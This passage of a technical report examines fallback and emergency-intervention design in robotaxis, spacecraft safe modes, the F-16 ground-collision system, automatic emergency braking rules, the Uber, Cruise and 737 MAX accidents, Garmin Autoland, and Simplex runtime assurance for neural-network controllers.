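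### Whether an unsafe stopping place is a failure

Manufacturers must report certain events to regulators after their vehicles go on sale, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed new wording for this item. SAE argued, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. SAE also argued that it does not require reports of conflicts that occur during the condition.

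SAE has a good practical reason for its position. A shoulder that is safe at noon may be dangerous in fog, so without a shared definition, each company would count safe stops differently, and the most careful company might appear to have the worst record. But by SAE's definition, a car that makes a controlled stop across a level crossing has succeeded, so if no train comes, the regulator may never learn that the car tends to stop there.

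A short list of places where stops must be reported would avoid most of the ambiguity. For example, regulators could require a report whenever a vehicle stops for more than two minutes on a level crossing, in a tunnel or in front of a fire station. They would probably have to put this in the regulation itself, since GlobalAutoRegs describes the May 2026 draft guidance as explaining the requirements without adding obligations.

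### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman combined the reports' timelines. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

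The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | On the road | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
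| −7.7 | She has just entered the crossing | Predicts that she will cross its lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The Nissan is heading towards her | Predicts paths that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Loses track of her about a second later, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Does not yet brake |
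| −0.25 | The robotaxi is travelling at 31 km/h | Detects occupied space ahead; commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her with its front bumper | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi moves off, dragging her | Does not recognise that a person is trapped |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | Has detected a problem with the car's movement, but still no trapped person |

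Cruise wrote in its summary of the reports that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her". According to Koopman, Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes.

The second movement had a different cause. The software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by pulling over out of traffic, and it pulled over because it had classified the impact as a side collision. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, so the software estimated her position poorly. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

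The car's left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended because her body held the car back and made a front wheel spin. A wheel-slip monitor, which had no information about the person, detected the spin, and the software entered a degraded mode that slowed the car to a halt. This limited her injuries, as the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

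Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and the fallback worked as designed for the situation the software had inferred. But that inference was wrong, and the fallback relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of a pedestrian. Designers can reduce this danger by requiring stronger evidence for moving after a collision than for stopping. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. This car had classified a pedestrian directly ahead 0.3 seconds before impact and then could not locate her, which was reason enough to stay still.

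Waiting for a person would also have helped. Remote assistants had a video and audio link within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One later described seeing her on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. On a street with a speed limit of 40 km/h, waiting even a minute would have done little harm. On a fast motorway the danger from following traffic would be greater, so the right waiting time depends on the road.

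The EU's recovery rule might not have prevented the Cruise car from moving after the collision. The rule restricts a vehicle that leaves a minimal risk condition, but the Cruise car was still moving to reach one. A safer rule would apply to any movement after a collision, however the software classifies it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video to officials, with connection problems in three meetings, but had not pointed out the dragging. After the suspension, Cruise paused its operations nationwide. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November because it could make them pull over after some collisions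 "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise updated the software, its chief executive left, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

### When the stop does not last

A vehicle can also stop in a reasonable place and become a hazard later. After the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's gridlock. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of charge and that crews had to tow them. According to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Waymo staff and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to get through the jam and clear the cars.

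A stopped electric car still uses energy to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts (an assumed figure), a car with 6 kilowatt-hours left can wait for two hours, after which it cannot move out of the way when an operator asks it to. The operating envelope should therefore include a reserve of energy for waiting and then moving off. A car should leave for a charger, or decline a trip into a crowd, while it still has that reserve.

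Changes in the surroundings can also make stopping unsafe. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local reports from 18 November 2026. Water was coming up through manhole covers on Oak Street, and a Waymo stopped in front of it, blocking one of the only passable lanes. Other drivers steered into deeper water to get round the car. Avoiding the flood was sensible for the Waymo, but stopping there moved part of the danger to other people.

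Recovery was also slow. On Fell Street, three support specialists needed half an hour of false starts to move one occupied car to the right-hand lane. Another passenger's car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it reached one flooded street after another. Each of those stops may have been correct, but together they suggest the trip should not have continued. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but stalled cars were already blocking streets.

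Storms and traffic jams affect many cars at once, and the blackout of December 2025 stalled 1,600 Waymos. A designer who assesses the fallback one car at a time will miss the combined effect. If one stopped car blocks a lane for half an hour, traffic can usually find another route, but fifty cars stopped by the same storm may block those routes too. An operator can act earlier than any one car by watching the forecast and withdrawing the fleet before the streets flood.

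### How a spacecraft pauses

Safe mode is the spacecraft equivalent of the minimal risk condition. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes how it works on craft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), including Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004.

A monitor on the spacecraft compares a measurement such as voltage or temperature with a threshold, often waiting for several bad readings in a row before it triggers a pause. The computer then cancels the commands it was carrying out, switches off nonessential equipment and turns the spacecraft to an angle at which it will neither overheat nor freeze. It changes to a low-gain antenna, which sends data slowly but needs less exact aiming, and opens a link to Earth. Then it waits for engineers to find the cause of the problem.

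JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) requires a spacecraft to be able to hold a safe state for at least two weeks. If the aims of safe mode conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, receiving commands second and sending data third. The spacecraft must not restart ordinary work it has cancelled, so people decide when the pause ends. This is stricter than the EU's rule for vehicles, which accepts a self-check.

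Cassini also had a procedure for restoring lost contact with Earth. A timer counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the craft entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a signal. It then tried its spare radio parts in turn, pausing five to seven hours after each change so that engineers could try to make contact. After almost six days, it switched to its spare computer and began again. A fallback that depends on outside help needs a similar procedure, because the fault may have cut off that help.

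Cassini entered safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and November 2010. Operators' mistakes caused two of these events and cosmic rays caused two. The other two came from an oversensitive software setting and a misalignment between two star trackers, which are cameras that work out the craft's direction from the stars. Cassini survived all six pauses, but pausing became riskier after it reached Saturn. It then needed three course corrections on each orbit, so a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned route. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation* noted that the 2007 event came two days before one of the largest manoeuvres of the orbital mission.

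Engineers had shortened Cassini's recovery from safe mode by adding a response that switched the spacecraft to its high-gain antenna an hour after it entered that mode. The switch raised the data rate to Earth from 5 to 1,896 bits per second, cutting the time needed to send a megabyte of diagnostic data from more than 18 days to about 70 minutes.

Recovering from one pause can also cause the next. *Juno's Lessons Learned at Earth Fly-by* (Bryant, 2017) describes how the Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode three times around its pass by Earth. Safe mode started when the battery's voltage fell to 28.7 volts, which happened in the Earth's shadow with the battery still almost half full. The team had been tracking the battery's percentage of charge and believed that safe mode would start at 38%.

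During the recovery, a cooler on a star tracker kept a setting that the interrupted commands would normally have changed. The tracker warmed up, the cooler drew too much current, and Juno entered safe mode again. A timer that renewed safe mode after 24 hours caused the third event. The team believed that leaving safe mode reset the timer, but it still included five hours from launch and five from the first event, so it ran out 14 hours into the second. To avoid such errors, engineers need to test leaving a safe state as thoroughly as entering it, and to check which settings and timers carry over from the pause.

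### When Cassini could not afford to stop

Safe mode is useful only while a spacecraft can safely coast. To enter orbit around Saturn, Cassini had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes and slow down by 626 metres per second. The *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* shows that Saturn's gravity would capture Cassini 78 minutes into the burn. Harwood (2004) reports in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation* that a usable orbit required more than 85 minutes of thrust, and that engineers had seven hours to complete the burn. Recovery from safe mode would have taken at least 48 hours, by which time Cassini would have flown past the planet.

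People on Earth could not have stepped in either. Signals took 84 minutes to travel each way, so news that the burn had started would reach Earth 12 minutes before the burn's planned end. An immediate reply would have reached Cassini 72 minutes after that planned end.

For critical events such as Cassini's burn, JPL reverses the usual priorities and puts completing the event above the safety of the spacecraft. Before the burn, Cassini's engineers disabled the monitors for equipment the burn did not need, including the radio and the main computer. A separate computer controlled the craft's direction and could finish the burn without the main one. The engineers left the monitors for direction and thrust on, because a fault in either could ruin the manoeuvre.

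If one of those monitors had raised an alarm, Cassini would have shut down the engine, tried to correct the fault and resumed its commands from the last marked point. It would have used its second engine, which could start about ten minutes later, because the first needed at least two hours to cool. Cassini could therefore pause briefly, but only if it restarted automatically. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the general rule that critical commands resume after the fault response, while cancelled routine commands wait for people on the ground.

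Cassini entered orbit as planned. Its engineers had decided in advance which faults could interrupt the burn, for how long, and when normal protection would return. The delivery robot could follow similar rules during the few seconds it spends on the road. It would respond to a low-battery warning or a lost connection only after reaching the far kerb, but could still stop for an obstacle in its path.

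## Acting when delay is the greater danger

Cassini's engineers knew long in advance when a pause would be dangerous, but a pilot diving towards a hillside or a driver about to hit a stopped lorry has no such notice. An emergency system in an aircraft or a car may therefore run for years without acting, then have a second or two in which to act correctly. It shares the controls with a person who usually needs no help. It has to act early enough to prevent a crash, but if it acts too early, it takes control from someone who was about to deal with the problem and may itself cause a crash.

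### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Many fighter pilots die by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. When a crash is imminent, the system takes the controls and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

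An introduction by the FAA VAIL Project divides such a system into a monitor and an avoidance controller. The aircraft uses GPS to find its position on a digital map of terrain heights loaded before the flight. The monitor continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, which differs from its current path, and scans the map for the ground near that predicted path. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The controller then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

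A simplified formula shows why the monitor has to predict a path and cannot just watch the altitude. The height an aircraft loses in a recovery from a dive is roughly

h = V t sin γ + (V²/a)(1 − cos γ)

V is the speed, γ the dive angle, *t* the delay before the pull takes effect, and *a* the net acceleration that bends the path upwards. At 200 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a net acceleration of 4 g, the aircraft loses about 240 metres from a 30-degree dive and 680 metres from a 60-degree dive. In level flight over flat ground it loses no height. A fixed minimum height that allowed for the steep dive would make low flying impossible, whereas a system that predicts the aircraft's path lets a pilot fly level at 100 metres without intervening.

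The prediction has to match the real aircraft closely. If the model assumes a harder pull than the aircraft can manage, the recovery will start too late, and if it assumes a weaker one, the system will take control from pilots who are in no danger. The FAA VAIL Project's more detailed guide therefore recommends having the autopilot fly the escape manoeuvre many times, in simulation or in the air, and fitting the model to the recorded data.

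### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so nuisance warnings can reduce the protection it provides. Suppose one version prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on 30% of flights, while another prevents 90% and always stays on. If the dangerous flights are spread evenly, the first prevents about 69% of collisions and the second 90%.

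The ranking also affects when the system acts. Pilots on strafing runs dive at the ground on purpose and pull up late. A flight-test engineer quoted by Airforce Technology said the system had to avoid interfering with these attacks and with low-level flying. The monitor waits until the recovery path reaches the terrain, so a pilot who intends to pull up has almost every chance to do so first. This leaves little spare height, and an error in the map or the model uses up some of it.

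Pilots also wanted the final say, and the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. But Mark Skoog, one of the engineers, recalls in an account quoted by NLR that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through its minimum altitude. A disoriented pilot is likely to push the stick the wrong way. A separate off switch avoids some of this danger, because a pilot is less likely to operate it by accident than to lean on the stick.

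The pilot takes back control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Popular Science describes two recoveries in Nevada in 2020 after hard manoeuvres made the pilots lose consciousness. Auto GCAS took over about 790 metres above the ground in January and about 1,220 metres in July. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The system only had to keep each aircraft from hitting the ground until its pilot could fly again, so it didn't need to land the aircraft.

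Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count for the F-16, crediting the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also lists 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s. Since the F-22 has one seat, the combined total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

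Counting an event as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easier to establish for an unconscious pilot than for a distracted one. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The FAA VAIL Project reports that deaths from these collisions have fallen to zero since the system was installed. Even if the exact rate is uncertain, the record is strong evidence that pilots can accept a machine that takes control late and briefly.

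### Braking before a driver does

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the same idea to cars, but a lorry stopped ahead isn't on the car's map, so the car has to detect it with a camera or radar. It also has to predict whether the driver will respond. As with the delivery robot's monitor, catching more hazards means more false alarms, and a needless stop on a motorway may cause the car behind to crash.

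The faster a car is moving, the earlier it must brake to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. If it can decelerate at *a*, it must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle, where *v* is its speed. At 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. Steering round the obstacle takes about the same time at any speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds.

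At 40 km/h, the car can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle and still brake in time to avoid it. At 80 km/h, it must start braking half a second before that point. If it waits until then, it will hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h.

Honda, Nissan and other companies raised this trade-off when the US regulator NHTSA proposed its braking rule. NHTSA replied in the 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that steering works only if there is a free lane, enough room and a driver able to manage the manoeuvre at speed. It added that the rule does not dictate how the system responds when a driver steers. A manufacturer could therefore have the system cancel the braking once the driver turns the wheel, but that does not help a driver who was about to turn it.

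### What the US rule requires

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* covers cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kilograms when loaded. The system must warn the driver and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, or with a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests cover lower speeds, and the car must not touch the vehicle in front.

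| Vehicle ahead | Test speed if the driver does not brake | Test speed if the driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g from the same speed, 12–40 metres ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

Testers drive on a dry, smooth surface in clear weather, never towards a low sun. They test pedestrian braking in daylight and in the dark. A pass therefore covers a fairly small set of conditions, and a driver in sleet cannot rely on the same result.

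Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, because flat metal has confused some sensors. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars in the lanes on either side. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver in either test. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, but NHTSA answered that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre drag and is unlikely to cause a crash.

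Several industry groups objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass these two tests without making false braking rarer on real roads. NHTSA accepted that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and kept them as a minimum. It declined to require records of the design process or stored data from each time the system brakes hard. Stored data would be more useful than another track test because they would show what the system responded to in traffic. However, Volkswagen warned that judging an activation usually requires camera images that most cars can't store.

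The rule's no-contact requirement is stricter than the UN regulation, which permits some low-speed contact. Three of the eleven cars in NHTSA's 2020 research avoided a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 72.4 km/h. One of six cars from model year 2023 avoided contact at least once in every required test with a vehicle ahead, but it passed the hardest test in only two of five attempts. NHTSA took this as proof that manufacturers could comply by September 2029. It seems to be weaker evidence that they could build a system that passes consistently than that they could build one capable of passing.

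On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 2031. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. The 2029 deadline stands until it adopts the proposal. An industry lawsuit against the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, as quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

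Most new cars already brake automatically, but to a much lower standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary scheme have met its last target. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by about 16 km/h in one of two tests, run at 19 and 40 km/h, or by about 8 km/h in both.

Even so, PARTS (2025), a research partnership between car manufacturers and the US government, found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic braking. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. These figures are based on data from 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*. MITRE also reports a reduction of up to 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries.

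Pedestrians have benefited much less. PARTS found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, whereas IIHS had earlier estimated a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. Darkness is one likely reason, since 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. The crash figures don't measure how often the systems brake unnecessarily, which is the other side of the trade-off.

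### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | In the car's software |
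|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the classification becomes "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Predicts that she will be partly in the car's path; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Predicts that she will be fully in its path, with no room to steer round; holds back from braking |
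| 0.2 | The hold ends; a warning sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 63 km/h |

For one second after detecting an emergency, Uber's software withheld hard braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator in the driver's seat took over first. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. This left the operator to do more, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

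A rough calculation separates the effect of the delay from that of the poor predictions. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 69 km/h and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking then, with the brakes taking a third of a second to build up and then slowing it at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. To stop short of her, it would have had to start braking about 1.6 seconds before impact, slightly before the software first predicted that she would be in its path. The delay therefore made the collision much more severe, but the poor predictions had already left the car too little time to stop.

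Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that might not be moving. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. A simpler system that tracked her movement without classifying her would have had several seconds of evidence that she was crossing the road.

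The car, a Volvo, came with such a backup, but Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving, so the two would not interfere. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber later removed the suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's system on.

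The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. The car's design made that failure far more dangerous because the operator was the only protection against a hazard the car could no longer avoid. The software also warned the operator only a fifth of a second before impact.

### The 737 MAX software

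Boeing's flight-control software failed in the opposite way, by acting forcefully when nothing was wrong. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to lower the nose of the 737 MAX when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail. The failure contributed to two crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

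The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a repair shop miscalibrated it. Ethiopia's investigators reported that the left sensor on the Ethiopian flight reached 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. In both cases the software received a clear but false signal of an emergency, so requiring more confidence in the reading would not have helped.

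One MCAS activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 in an earlier version of the design. A pilot could stop the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. The design limited each activation but not the total movement. If a crew reverses 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, for example, four activations leave the stabiliser 4 degrees out of place.

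Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise and counter a faulty activation within a few seconds. But the same faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crew had to deal with several apparent problems at once. The Lion Air pilots' manuals also did not describe MCAS.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the redesign in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The software now compares the two sensors' readings and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. It activates MCAS only once for each period of high angle of attack and limits the total stabiliser movement so that the crew can always control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

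On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, so the comparison alone would have kept MCAS off. The other two changes cover cases the comparison would miss, such as both sensors being wrong in the same direction. The software doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because crews can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

Auto GCAS hands control back as soon as the aircraft is safe, which assumes that the pilot can fly. Garmin's Autoland is for flights on which the pilot may be unable to. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

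Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet (about 7,000 metres). The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

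According to the operator, Buffalo River, neither pilot was incapacitated, and they chose to leave Autoland in control while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The company's chief executive cited cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" nature of the system. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the same account, also from the operator. The FAA, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), confirmed only that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system was activated.

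Loss of cabin pressure is a sensible trigger, since a person without oxygen at that height may have only minutes of clear thought, and waiting for a pilot to stop responding would use up some of that time. But it does not prove that the pilots are unconscious. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and the controller cleared the runway for an aircraft that seemed to have no one able to fly it. The false report did no harm here, but a more accurate message, such as "cabin pressure lost, pilot condition unknown", would have prompted the same precautions.

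The all-or-nothing design also limited the pilots' choices. They could either accept the whole automatic landing or take back full control, in cloud and icing conditions, while looking for the fault. According to one of the broadcasts, the landing was 19 minutes away. Unlike a five-second pull-up, an intervention that long leaves time for intermediate choices, such as letting the crew speak to the controller or pick another runway while the autopilot keeps flying.

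### Where the design rules conflict

Auto GCAS and Uber's software both delayed acting on purpose to avoid false alarms. On the F-16, Auto GCAS calculates how long it can wait and still recover the aircraft. Uber's software always waited one second, even when the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. An emergency system should therefore calculate, in each situation, the latest moment at which acting can still prevent the accident. If it detects a hazard after that moment, it should act at once to reduce the harm.

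In the redesigned 737 MAX, MCAS checks its evidence against a second source and switches off if the two disagree. That rule is safe only if someone else can manage without the system. An airliner crew can fly without MCAS, and a driver can usually still brake if automatic braking switches off. A driverless car has no one to take over, so switching off its emergency braking when its radar detects an obstacle that its camera does not would repeat Uber's mistake. The car might instead brake moderately when one sensor detects an obstacle and fully when both do.

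The limits on how often a machine may act and how much force it may use also depend on the danger. MCAS should activate only once because a second activation is more likely to come from a bad sensor than from a second emergency. An F-16 with an unconscious pilot may need one recovery to clear a ridge and another to clear the next, so the same limit could kill the pilot. A 737 crew must be able to overpower a faulty MCAS with the control column, but an F-16 pilot's accidental pressure on the stick must not defeat a correct recovery.

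The F-16's ranking, which puts avoiding harm and interference ahead of rescue, also assumes that the pilot is nearly always right, but the delivery robot has nobody aboard. If the robot is halfway across a road when a van approaches, and its sensors disagree about the van's speed, doing nothing leaves it in the van's path. Its designers need to choose a default for that case, such as continuing to the nearer kerb, and test it as carefully as the ordinary crossing.

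## Enforcing limits while the machine runs

Auto GCAS protects an F-16 from flying into the ground. The same arrangement, which engineers call runtime assurance, can hold other machines to other limits, such as a top speed, a minimum gap or the edge of a permitted area. A component checks the primary controller's commands and replaces or corrects any that would take the machine past a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the primary controller can be a person, conventional software or a neural network, because the check doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions.

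*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime assurance needs a backup controller and a condition for switching to it, as well as a monitor. A monitor that only raises alarms can't enforce the machine's limits.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, called Simplex, has four parts. A primary controller normally runs the machine. A backup controller can do much less, often only stop the machine, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks whether the next command is safe, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the motors.

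The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to distinguish the allowed states, in which the machine is breaking no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states, defined by speed as well as position, from which the backup can keep it within its limits indefinitely. A monitor that waits until the machine reaches the edge of the allowed states will switch too late. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies the idea to radio networks, calls confusing the allowed states with the safe set a common error.

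With a safe set defined, the safety argument has four steps:

1. The machine starts in the safe set.
2. Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts the state the machine will be in at the next check if it carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through, and the machine is still in the safe set at the next check.
4. If the predicted state is outside, the switch connects the backup instead. The machine hasn't left the safe set yet, so the backup can keep it there.

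The same reasoning applies at every check, so the machine never leaves the safe set and never breaks a limit. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the primary controller behaves, so engineers can install a new version of its neural network every week without repeating the proof. But they have to get the starting state, the prediction and the backup right.

A backup can keep the machine safe without stopping it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly it in a circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft's backup might move it to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour.

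### Simplex around a neural network

Simplex dates from 1994, when engineers wanted to try out new controllers safely on critical equipment. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks on two real machines, a balancing pendulum and a small rover. In each case everything ran on one circuit board, which a hypervisor (software that splits a computer into isolated parts) divided in two. The network ran in one part, and the monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors were in the other, so a crash or a break-in on the network's side could not reach the motors directly.

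The pendulum is an upright pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers approximated the safe set using a single number, xᵀPx, where *P* is a matrix they found by optimisation. The number is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly rebalance it. In one test, the network responded badly to a push and the number rose. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network took over again once the number fell below 0.1.

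The controller had to issue a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor also checked that the network's output was fresh, so the backup could take over if it came late.

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 2. Their monitor checked only the pendulum's present state, so a single bad command could in principle have pushed it beyond recovery before the next check. They say a guarantee requires the prediction, but they had little computing time to spare, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the estimated region while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no state from which the backup would fail. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the estimate was cautious for this pendulum.

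The rover used a lidar to drive down a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 metre per second in a middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. These limits prevented a collision when the researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar scans.

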